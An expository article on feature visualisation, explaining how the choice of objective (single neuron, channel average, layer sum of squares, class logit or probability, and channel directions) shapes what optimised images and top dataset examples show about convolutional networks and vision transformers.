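# How the choice of objective unit shapes what feature visualisation claims

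## What feature visualisation is and what has to be chosen

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what some part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, then either constructs an input that activates it strongly or finds the inputs in a dataset that activate it most. The method was developed mainly on image classifiers, and most of the evidence about it still comes from them. Neuroscientists had the idea first. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and at certain angles. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents feature visualisation as the same experiment on an artificial neural network.

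One advantage of studying an artificial network rather than a cat's brain is that anyone with the network's weights can compute exactly how each pixel affects each internal number. But there are a great many of these numbers, and someone has to choose which one to look at.

### From pixels to a block of activations

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and outputs a score for every class it covers, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". Between the input and the output are layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from the activations of the layer before. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the usual account of a classifier trained on photographs, in which the early layers respond to edges and simple textures, later layers to more complex textures and patterns, and the last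 convolutional layers to objects or parts of objects.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, often several hundred, and applies each one at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, and the channels stack into a block. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe this block as a cube with two axes for position and a third for the filter. A neuron is a single cell of the cube, one channel at one position. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels has 98,000 neurons but only 500 filters, because all the neurons in a channel share one. GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the classifier that much of this research examines, has more than 5,000 channels across nine such layers, so even one picture per channel makes a large collection.

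### Activation maximisation

The objective is the single number, computed from the activations, that the researcher wants the image to make as large as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the name "activation maximization" to the following procedure, which keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts the image:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
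2. Run it through the network and compute the objective.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the number would rise or fall as each pixel changed.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective, then return to step 2. Stop when the number no longer rises by much.

Each round replaces the image x with x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x, where a(x) is the objective and ε is the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of gradient but changes the weights instead of the image. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image to a fixed norm (its overall size) after every step, because otherwise more extreme pixel values could raise the activation without any change in the pattern. A first-layer unit needs no search. It computes a weighted sum w · x, which is largest among images of equal norm when x is proportional to w, so the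 picture is simply the filter. In deeper layers the objective has many peaks, and following the gradient guarantees at best a local one.

Without further constraints, the procedure tends to produce noise when run on a modern classifier. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that maximises one network's "bell pepper" output. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees nothing recognisable in it. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and fine-grained patterns that never occur in them can still combine to produce a very high activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspect that the steps at which a network shrinks its grids also create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. The remedy is a regulariser, a penalty or operation that favours more natural images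 during the search. In probabilistic terms, this is an image prior, an assumption about which images are likely in the first place. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at each step. Others randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements keep growing (the 2017 images went through 2,560 such steps, with rotations of up to five degrees). The strongest kind restricts the search to images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate.

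### Dataset examples

A researcher can also use existing photographs instead of constructing an image, by running a large collection through the network, ranking them by the objective and keeping the top few, commonly nine. These dataset examples are easy to read because they are real pictures, and photographs from the middle of the ranking show what activates the unit moderately.

Things occur together in photographs, so if the top images show a bird on a branch, we can't tell from them alone whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. The choice of images also depends on the cut-off for a strong response. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that when strong responses are rare, most of the images above a threshold lie only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can swap many of them and make the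 unit appear to mean something else. They derive this mathematically and check it on a two-dimensional toy distribution, which is quite different from photographs. A whole photograph can also show more than the unit responds to. In the vision transformer (a network that handles an image as a sequence of patches) examined in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), early features often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the researchers displayed patches instead of images.

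An optimised image contains fewer features that merely happen to appear alongside what the unit responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call the link between image and unit causal, reasoning that everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire more. This is only partly true with a strong prior, which also adds things to the image. Optimisation's other weakness is that it usually produces one extreme image, whereas a dataset provides a range.

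The two kinds of evidence work well as checks on each other. For channel 143 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first obtained an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images to differ. Some of these had no eyes, but all had fur. The photographs with the highest activations were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble a dog's coat.

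### From 2009 to 2017

Erhan and colleagues trained small networks without labels on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They began each search from nine different random images and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. At 20 × 20 pixels, this was no longer true. They doubted that high-level units would still have simple visualisations on larger images, but thought that convolutional networks might solve this problem.

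*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the approach to convolutional classifiers. For some years afterwards, the main problem was legibility. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced several regularisers because earlier versions had produced less recognisable pictures. In the same year, a group at Google released DeepDream, which drives all the activations in a layer at once. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall its psychedelic output and the small art movement that followed in a Google blog post. By 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could publish a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet and a list of possible objectives.

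Their recipe has changed little. The experiments in *Probing the Probes* (2025) still use the 2017 transformations, because optimisation without them still produces high-frequency artefacts. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes gradient ascent on a model that predicts human brain responses, and calls the method a qualitative probe.

### Two choices: position and axis

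Activation maximisation can be applied to any number with a usable gradient, and a network has a great many of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a "unit" as any single-valued function of the input.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images by maximising a class's logit than by maximising its probability. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is to suppress rival classes, which need not make an object of that class appear in the image. The probability may also just be harder to optimise. Nguyen and colleagues report good results with the logarithm of the probability, which favours the second explanation because the same image maximises the probability and its logarithm.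 However, Olah and his co-authors tried a closely related trick and saw no benefit. Nguyen and colleagues used a learned image prior, which may account for the disagreement.

In a convolutional layer, the choice of number has two parts. One is the choice of aggregation. A channel has a value at every position in the image, so the researcher must either take the value at one position or pool the values, most often by averaging.

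The other part concerns the channels. At each position, the layer gives one number per channel, and these numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis for each channel. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of channels. For example, 0.8 of one channel minus 0.6 of another gives a single number at each position, which is no harder to maximise than one channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. The network's own channels or neurons form the native basis, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes neurons as the native coordinates of a representation. Any other full set of independent directions would describe the same activations without loss. Geometry alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the native axes, though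 the architecture or the training might.

Aggregation and basis are separate decisions. One can measure a channel at one position or as an average, and a direction likewise.

The choice of basis matters mainly because many channels do not respond to just one recognisable thing. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example is unit 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This unit is a whole channel, though the literature usually calls it a neuron. According to Olah and colleagues in *Zoom In*, no subtle property common to cats and cars explains these responses, since the optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as distinct elements. Perhaps some other direction in the same layer separates the cats from the cars.

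### From an image to a concept

Feature visualisation shows that a particular image makes a particular number large. People usually want to conclude from this that the network has a concept of whatever the image shows, but that conclusion takes several further steps, each of which can fail.

The content of the picture may not come from the unit, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum or the prior may have added something. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with a powerful prior it is unclear where a given visual element originated. In one reassuring test, they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised it with a generator network trained on ordinary photographs. The images came out in the swapped colours, so the prior had not overridden the classifier, at least for colour.

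The image that truly maximises a unit's activation can also be untypical of the images that activate it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) borrows an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron detects random noise, responding more strongly the more probable an image is under the noise distribution. The single most probable image is a flat grey square, so optimisation returns that, although practically every sample of the noise looks like television static. A milder version of the problem arises whenever a unit has several facets, or kinds of input that each activate it, and the visualisation shows only one.

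Someone then has to describe the picture in words. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets, and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat activate the unit, but they are animals as well as pets, so someone who sees only these top images can't tell which label is right. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such labels by generating new pictures from each one with a text-to-image model and checking whether the unit responded. In the second-to-last layer of the classifier ResNet-50, labels from earlier methods activated their units between 45 and 58 per cent of the time on average, and labels from the new method 86 per cent. The new method screens its labels with this same test, which explains part of its lead, so the low figures for the older labels are more informative. In a smaller network,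 one unit's top images had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards"; the coat label had an activation rate of 0.98 and the beards label 0.26.

The last step is to draw conclusions about the network from the unit. Leavitt and Morcos object that a picture of a neuron encourages people to assume that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task and that it is representative of the whole network. The picture doesn't establish either assumption. The image may also not be specific to its unit. For example, an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" is likely to increase the output for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike.

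*Zoom In* shows how much other evidence is needed to support a claim about what a unit detects. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that certain GoogLeNet channels detect curves, and feature visualisation supplies only two of them, the optimised images and the photographs that activate the channels most. For the rest, they tested the channels on artificial curves, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and its neighbour started, read the weights that build the detectors, traced which later units use them, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. Even so, they do not rule out that something else occasionally activates the channels.

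The choice of unit affects all of these steps, because activation maximisation returns an image for every objective, including one that plays no distinct part in the network's computation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published optimised images for directions in activation space drawn at random, without regard to what the network had learned, and those images are readable too. They picked the images by hand for readability, so the images show only that readable pictures exist for directions other than the native axes, not how common they are.

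## Where to measure: one position, the spatial average or the whole layer

A researcher can measure a channel at one position, average it over the whole grid, or combine every activation in the layer. They can also maximise one of the classifier's outputs instead of hidden-layer activations. *Feature Visualization* lists five objectives of this kind. In the table below, h(i, j, c) is the activation of channel c at row i and column j, N is the number of positions, and z(k) is the logit of class k.

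| Objective | Formula | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | h(i, j, c) | A strong match at one chosen position |
| Channel average | (1/N) · Σ h(i, j, c), over all i and j | Matches at as many positions as possible |
| Layer | Σ h(i, j, c)², over all i, j and c | Strong activation anywhere, in any channel |
| Class logit | z(k) | Anything that adds to the score of class k |
| Class probability | exp z(k) / Σ exp z(m), over all classes m | A score for class k that is high compared with the other classes |

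Some texts, including *Learned Features*, write the channel objective as a sum over positions instead of an average. For images of a fixed size, the same image maximises both. But the sum is N times larger, where N is the number of positions, so a penalty on unnatural images has less effect unless the researcher raises the penalty by the same factor.

### One match or many

A neuron's activation depends only on its receptive field, the region of the image that feeds into it. Pixels outside that region have zero gradient, so only the regulariser changes them during the search. For a neuron that detects wheels, the best image has one wheel in the right place within the receptive field.

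The channel average gives every position the same weight, 1/N. Once the image contains one good wheel, starting a second elsewhere usually raises the average more than perfecting the first. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the documentation of a software library for feature visualisation, sets this as an exercise for the reader. Its answer is that the average should produce the same feature repeatedly, and the neuron objective a single instance. The page doesn't yet demonstrate this prediction, because it has a placeholder where the pictures should go.

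The objectives can rank the same two images differently. Suppose a channel has a 2 × 2 grid of positions. Image A produces an activation of 8 at one position and 0 at the other three, and image B produces 3 at all four.

| Objective | Image A | Image B | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron, at A's active position | 8 | 3 | A |
| Channel average | 8/4 = 2 | 12/4 = 3 | B |
| Sum of squares | 8² = 64 | 4 × 3² = 36 | A |

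If we had picked one of the other three positions for the single neuron, B would have won by 3 to 0.

These objectives differ more on larger grids. Suppose one response has a single peak of height p and is zero elsewhere, while another has height q at all N positions. The peaked response scores higher on the single neuron at the peak when p is larger than q, on the sum of squares when p is larger than √N · q, and on the average when p is larger than N · q. On a 14 × 14 grid, the peak therefore has to be more than 14 times as high as the even response to score higher on the sum of squares, and more than 196 times as high to score higher on the average. Real cases are less extreme, because neighbouring receptive fields overlap and one object activates several positions.

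Maximising a channel's spatial average can make an object detector look like a texture detector. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' heads, and a fragment (an eye with some fur around it) produces three eighths of the full response. More fragments than whole heads fit in an image, so the image with the highest average may be filled with eyes and fur. Someone who sees only that image would probably conclude that the channel detects fur.

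Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel average. Its appendix, which shows every channel of GoogLeNet, compares this objective directly with the neuron objective. In layer 3a the receptive fields are small, and the channel images show one texture tiled across the image. By layer 4c there are channels for palm trees, wheels and dogs on leads, and the appendix advises that it can often help to look at the neuron objective instead. This advice is an impression from people who had looked at thousands of these images, and they don't count how many channels would get a different description under the other objective.

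Repetition can have causes other than averaging. Nguyen and colleagues show images optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier whose last layers are fully connected and don't average over positions. Several contain scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Their survey offers two explanations: the network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or adding fragments may be much easier than assembling a coherent object when the search adjusts pixels separately. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) found that the small classifier MobileNet produced clusters of ladybirds and butterflies, while InceptionV3, a larger one, produced more coherent scenes. They attribute this to MobileNet's reliance on local features. Both networks average over positions just before the final layer, so averaging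 can't explain the difference.

A unit may also respond to repetition itself. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature in a CLIP network, which is trained to match images with captions. The image optimised for this feature shows a crowd of people, but the objective sums the feature's activations over the whole image, so we'd expect a simple person detector to produce a crowd too. The photographs with the highest activations are better evidence that the feature responds to repetition, because they show many copies of one object, and the kind of object varies from photograph to photograph.

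To check whether a texture comes from averaging over positions, a researcher can optimise the same channel at a single position, using the neuron objective. If the result is one dog's head, the texture came from the averaging. If it is still fur, the channel probably responds to fur. The test is weaker in deep layers, where one receptive field may cover the entire image and have room for several heads.

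### Why the choice of neuron hardly matters

The neuron objective seems to raise a further problem, since a channel on a 14 × 14 grid has 196 neurons to choose from. In most cases it doesn't matter much which one the researcher takes. All of them apply the same filter to the layer below, whose channels also apply one filter everywhere, and so on down to the pixels. If we move the image by one grid step, the activations move by one position:

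h(i + 1, j, c) for the shifted image = h(i, j, c) for the original image

The best image for one neuron, shifted by one grid step, is therefore the best image for its neighbour. A grid step in a deep layer corresponds to several pixels, often 16 or more, and the match is exact only for shifts of whole steps. A picture for one neuron in the middle of the grid can therefore represent the whole channel, which is why Lucent uses the centre by default.

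The equality fails near the edges. Before applying a filter, most convolutional networks add a border of zeros, called padding, so that the grid doesn't shrink. The receptive field of a corner neuron lies partly on this border, which the search can't change, so the search can only fill in the part of the pattern that falls inside the image. The neuron might also respond to the border itself, as it would to a dark edge. Each layer adds its own padding, and where receptive fields are as large as the image, padding affects nearly every neuron to some degree. The central neuron is the safest choice, but it doesn't represent the others perfectly.

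### The layer objective and DeepDream

DeepDream, the best-known use of the layer objective, started from ordinary photographs. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) chose a layer and strengthened whatever it already detected in the picture. If a cloud looked a little like a bird, the first changes made it look more like one, which activated the bird features more strongly on the next pass, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky.

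The feedback follows from the formula. Write L for the sum of squares and x for the image. Then

∂L/∂x = 2 · Σ h(i, j, c) · ∂h(i, j, c)/∂x

where the sum runs over every neuron in the layer. The term ∂h/∂x is the change to the image that would raise one particular neuron, and its weight is that neuron's current activation. A neuron at 10 pulls the image ten times as hard as an equally sensitive neuron at 1, and a neuron at 0 doesn't pull at all.

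Google Research's *DeepDream* post released the code as a notebook, and Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* is a copy of it. One line of the code sets the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the activations, which is the gradient of half the sum of their squares. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The two gradients point the same way and the code rescales every step, so the difference doesn't affect the images.

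The layer objective strengthens whatever is already active, so the result depends on the starting image. Mordvintsev and his co-authors report that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. All searches of this kind depend somewhat on where they start, but with the layer objective the starting image also determines the target, which is fixed in a single-neuron objective.

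If the process runs for long enough, the original picture becomes irrelevant. The notebook feeds the output back in a hundred times, zooming in by 5 per cent each time. After a while, according to the notebook, random noise works just as well as a starting point. The patterns that emerge are then the ones the network amplifies most readily, and some appear more often than others in the notebook's results. The notebook can also steer the process with a second picture, the guide. For each position in the image, the code finds the position in the guide whose activations match best, and pushes the image's activations towards those.

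The sum of squares has another property, which matters more for the question of units. At each position, the activations of all the channels form a vector v. Suppose we describe this vector with rotated axes instead of the network's own channels, replacing v with Rv, where R is a rotation matrix (so RᵀR is the identity). The squared length doesn't change:

|Rv|² = vᵀRᵀRv = vᵀv = |v|²

For example, two channels with activations 3 and 4 give 9 + 16 = 25. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about 4.95 and 0.71, whose squares also add up to 25. This holds at every position, so each image has the same L and the same gradient whichever axes are used, and the search produces the same picture. A DeepDream image therefore isn't evidence for or against the channels being the right units for understanding a layer.

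L depends on the scale of the channels. In a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), doubling one channel's output and halving every weight applied to it would leave the network's function unchanged but quadruple that channel's contribution to L.

Several tools use the name for something else. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial maximises the mean activation of each chosen layer, and Salesforce's *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)* defines its "layer" objective as the average output. Neither squares the activations, so the argument from rotation doesn't apply. In the two-channel example, the mean is 3.5 on the original axes and about 2.8 on the turned ones. Averaging over channels amounts to picking the direction that gives every native channel equal weight. The mean also weights every active neuron equally, so strong activations no longer influence the optimisation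 more than weak ones. In the 2 × 2 example, the original DeepDream objective is higher for image A, but the tutorial's is higher for image B.

Mordvintsev and his co-authors thought a layer image gave a qualitative sense of how abstract the layer's features are. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. Their view seems about right, and neither version of the objective supports a claim about any individual feature.

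### Class logits and class probabilities

In many networks, a class objective also averages over positions, even though the classifier has only one score per class. The last convolutional layer produces a grid, the network averages each channel over it, and a final linear layer turns the averages into logits. Karjauv (2026) explains in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* that applying the linear layer at every position and then averaging the local logits would give the same result. A class logit in these networks is therefore the spatial average of a weighted combination of channels, and it rewards repetition for the same reason as the channel average does.

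Karjauv also measured how often averaging can hide the right class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, a ResNet-50 classified 7.2 per cent of images correctly. When Karjauv used the local logits instead, the right class ranked first in at least one grid cell for 38.9 per cent of images. The second measure is generous, since one correct cell is enough, but the result fits the idea that strong evidence from a small object is lost when it is averaged with the other positions.

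The pooling rule may also affect what a network learns. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) trained two versions of GoogLeNet, one that averaged each channel before the final layer and one that took its maximum. They reasoned that an average rises with every part of an object that the network finds, while a maximum rises only with the best part. The two versions classified about equally well (13.2 and 13.9 per cent top-5 error), but the averaging version was somewhat better at finding where the object was, with an error of 43.0 per cent against 45.3. The difference is modest, and the experiment changed the weights rather than the image, so it supports the reasoning about visualisation only indirectly.

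A class's probability can rise because a rival class is suppressed. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 0 and −2, where nothing in the image supports the first class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* gives this as the reason for maximising the logit, and reports that maximising the probability produced less distinct images.

The gradient of the logarithm of the probability shows both effects:

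∂ log p(k)/∂x = ∂z(k)/∂x − Σ p(m) · ∂z(m)/∂x

The first term raises the chosen class, while the second lowers all classes in proportion to their current probabilities and so lowers the strongest rivals most. As p(k) approaches 1, the two terms cancel and the search stalls, whereas the logit can keep growing. The gradient of the probability itself is this expression multiplied by p(k). With 1,000 classes, a search that starts from noise may begin with p(k) around 0.001, which makes the gradient about a thousand times smaller. That supports the suspicion that probabilities are harder to optimise. Some optimisers rescale each step and largely cancel this factor, which may partly explain why taking the logarithm has helped some researchers and not others.

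Nguyen and his co-authors argue for using the softmax probability because an image made for one class can also activate a similar class, as with the hartebeest and the impala. They recommend "selective stimuli", which activate one unit but not its neighbours. They apply the same softmax formula to hidden layers, computing it over all the units in the layer.

I think the two objectives show different things. The logit shows what adds to a class's score, which can include things that accompany the object. In *Inceptionism*, for instance, one network's images of dumbbells all had a muscular arm attached. The probability shows what separates the class from the classifier's other classes. Removing the impala class could therefore change the image that best separates hartebeests from everything else, although it would not change the hartebeest logit.

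### Ranking photographs

The same decision applies to dataset examples, although papers don't always mention it. Each photograph gives N activations per channel, but ranking photographs requires a single score for each photograph. If images A and B from the 2 × 2 example were photographs, the maximum over positions would rank A first and the average would rank B first. For a channel that responds to fur, the average tends to favour close-ups where fur fills the frame, while the maximum can also select a photograph with one small dog in the corner. An advantage of the maximum is that it has a location, so the researcher can crop the photograph to the relevant part.

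*Viraliency* (2017), a paper on predicting how popular an image will be, describes averaging only the N largest values in a channel. This gives the maximum when N is 1 and the ordinary average when N covers every position. On the example grid, the average of the top two values is 4 for A and 3 for B, and the average of the top three is 2.7 for A and 3 for B. Raising N from two to three therefore reverses the ranking. Nothing about the channel determines which N to use, and *Viraliency* calls choosing it tedious.

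An image can also be optimised for the maximum over positions. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) notes that, in training, a maximum sends the gradient to a single location while an average spreads it equally across all locations. In visualisation, the maximum therefore behaves much like the single-neuron objective, except that the starting noise determines which neuron is optimised.

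Network Dissection matches channels with labelled concepts without pooling each image. It takes a channel's activations at every position in every image and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. *Learned Features* explains that the method then checks how well the regions above the threshold overlap with regions that people have labelled with concepts such as "dog". A photograph may contribute a large region or none at all.

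Optimised images and photographs are harder to check against each other if the optimised image maximises a channel's average activation and the photographs are those with the highest maximum. Suppose the optimised image shows fur across the whole image, while the photographs each show a single dog. The channel could have two facets, but the difference could also come entirely from using the average for one and the maximum for the other.

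### Tokens in place of positions

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, by a vector called a token. Many models add a class token, which belongs to no patch and supplies the final prediction. The tokens take the place of positions and the entries of each vector take the place of channels. Ghiasi and his co-authors maximise

Σ f(p, i), over all patches p

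where f(p, i) is entry i of the vector for patch p. This is the channel sum under another name. Zhu and Cangelosi do much the same, pooling one hidden dimension over all tokens. Their transformer images came out more diffuse than the convolutional ones, which they put down to the way transformers process the whole image at once.

The analogy between convolutional networks and transformers is looser than the formula suggests. A convolutional network's architecture limits which part of the input a neuron can respond to, whereas attention in a transformer lets every token draw on every other token from the first layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers have no single equivalent of a convolutional activation map, and that the choice depends on the implementation.

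Ghiasi and colleagues were surprised at how local the tokens nevertheless remained. One feature in the fifth layer seemed to detect gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, it was active for the patches of road and not for the lizard. For the last layer, by contrast, they found that single patch tokens could often be used to classify the whole image. They took the part of the network that normally reads the class token and applied it, without retraining, to each patch token separately. The accuracy was 75.75 per cent averaged over the patches and 80.16 per cent for the best patch, compared with 84.20 per cent for the network used normally. They concluded that the last layer mixes the tokens in a way similar to average pooling. If so, choosing between one token and the average should matter much less in that layer than in earlier ones, since each token would already summarise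 the image.

Karjauv's measurements on transformers that do use average pooling support this. Two of these transformers predicted the object's class in at least one background cell for about 90 per cent of images. With the object masked, the figure fell to between 36 and 38 per cent. The three convolutional networks started lower, between 35 and 55 per cent, and fell by less. Masking also makes an image unnatural, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it seems clear that the background tokens had picked up information about the object. A token can therefore be highly activated even when the relevant thing isn't in its patch.

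The tokens are also not interchangeable in the way that neurons in one channel are. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes earlier work by Darcet and colleagues, who found that transformers develop a few tokens with unusually large norms, typically in parts of the image with little information. They proposed adding tokens, called registers, and retraining the network so that the patch tokens no longer carried these large values. If such an outlier is large in the dimension under study, it could dominate a sum over tokens, and a ranking by the maximum could return patches with little information, such as blank sky.

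Recent studies, such as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, tend to rank patches instead of whole images, which means measuring at single positions. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) takes the nine patch tokens that activate each feature most and has a vision-language model describe the patches. It treats registers and high-norm tokens as separate kinds of token that may have different roles, a difference that an average over all tokens would hide. The same choice arises in language models, where tokens are pieces of text.

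## Which axis to measure: channels, directions and the theory of special axes

After deciding where in the image to measure, a researcher still has to choose an axis in the space of channels. If v lists the weights that a direction gives to the channels, and h(i, j) is the vector of all channel activations at row i and column j, the objective at that position is a dot product:

v · h(i, j) = Σ v(c) · h(i, j, c), over all channels c

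A channel is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Suppose three channels have activations of 5, 2 and 7. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the second channel's activation, 2, and the weights (0.8, −0.6, 0) give 4 − 1.2 = 2.8.

Averaging the dot product over positions gives the same number as taking the dot product with the average activation vector, so here the choice of axis doesn't interfere with the choice of aggregation.

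### Mixing two channels

The simplest direction beyond a single channel gives two channels equal weight, as in the black-and-white mosaic that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made. The sum can be high even if only one channel responds, since activations of 10 and 0 add up to as much as 5 and 5. The two features probably blended in the mosaic because an image can be both black-and-white and a mosaic. Two channels that respond to different objects would compete for space in the image, and if one has much larger activations than the other, the weaker one may have little influence on the result.

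*Feature Visualization* also interpolates between channels. For two channels a and b, the objective is

(1 − t) · h(a) + t · h(b)

where t runs from 0 to 1 in steps, with one image per step. The images change gradually along the sequence, but the method encourages this. It includes a small extra term that rewards similar activations in the lower layers, and the images share some of their underlying parameters. A smooth sequence is therefore weak evidence that the network itself represents a continuum between the two channels. Olah and his co-authors admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether any directions were particularly meaningful.

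### Strength and angle

A dot product with v grows with the length of the activation vector as well as with its alignment to v, so a long vector can have a higher dot product than a better-aligned one. Suppose v = (1, 0) and two images produce the activations a = (3, 0) and b = (4, 4). The dot product is higher for b, at 4 compared with 3, even though a points exactly along v and b points 45 degrees away from it.

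| Score | a = (3, 0) | b = (4, 4) | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with v | 3 | 4 | b |
| Cosine of the angle to v | 1 | 0.71 | a |
| Dot product × cosine | 3 | 2.83 | a |

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses the product in the last row. Its general form is

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| · |v|)ⁿ

With n = 0 this is the plain dot product, and with n = 1 it is the product in the table. Raising n to 2 lowers b's score to 2 and leaves a's at 3. The cosine alone would overcorrect, since even a negligible activation of (0.01, 0) has a perfect cosine. The formula also needs a safeguard in code, because with n = 1 it gives (−3, 0) a score of 3. That vector points in exactly the wrong direction, but squaring removes the sign.

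With the cosine, a channel objective's score falls when other channels respond, because the length |h| includes every channel at that position. For a channel that detects dogs' heads, the search would favour images that avoid exciting the channels for fur and ears, even though real dogs excite those channels too.

Cosine similarity also makes the choice of axis depend on how activations are aggregated across positions. Suppose v = (1, 1) and the activations at two positions are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with v, but their average, (1, 1), has a cosine of 1. The atlas objective avoids this by measuring at a single position.

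The same work reports that whitening the activations can improve the images, for reasons its authors don't fully understand. Whitening rescales the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. This can change the direction being measured, so a whitened channel objective may no longer measure a single channel. For example, if two channels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, whitening both the activations and the first channel's axis produces a measurement proportional to the first channel minus 0.8 times the second.

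### Why a nonlinearity makes some axes special

Consider two layers with no nonlinearity between them. The first computes h = Wx and the second computes y = Uh. If R is a rotation, we can replace W with RW and U with URᵀ, and the output stays the same:

URᵀ · RWx = UWx

The network computes the same function as before, but every coordinate of h now means something different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. There is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of an embedding to mean anything. A researcher can still study a direction found another way, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

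A ReLU between the layers breaks the argument, because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotated network therefore computes a different function. Elhage and his co-authors call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its axes special in this way.

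Some changes of axes do survive a nonlinearity. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, study the invertible matrices A for which some other matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

where σ is the activation function. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) summarises their result, the matrices that work for ReLU are those that reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a similar result for sigmoid and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU: every permitted matrix is a reordering combined with a rescaling. A channel's number is therefore arbitrary, and in a ReLU network an activation of 10 in one channel needn't mean the same as 10 in another. But the axis itself is fixed, and so is the order in which it ranks images. Godfrey and colleagues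 speculate that this may justify the habit of interpreting individual units instead of arbitrary combinations.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the activation function shapes what a network learns. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) describes earlier experiments that varied which directions an activation function singles out, and how many. The learned representations changed accordingly. However, those experiments included no function that treats all directions alike, so they couldn't establish whether special directions cause representations to fall into discrete clusters.

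### A special axis can still be mixed

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one thing. Elhage and his co-authors think it makes sense to ask whether a unit is monosemantic only if the basis is privileged, and they stress that even then features often don't line up with the axes.

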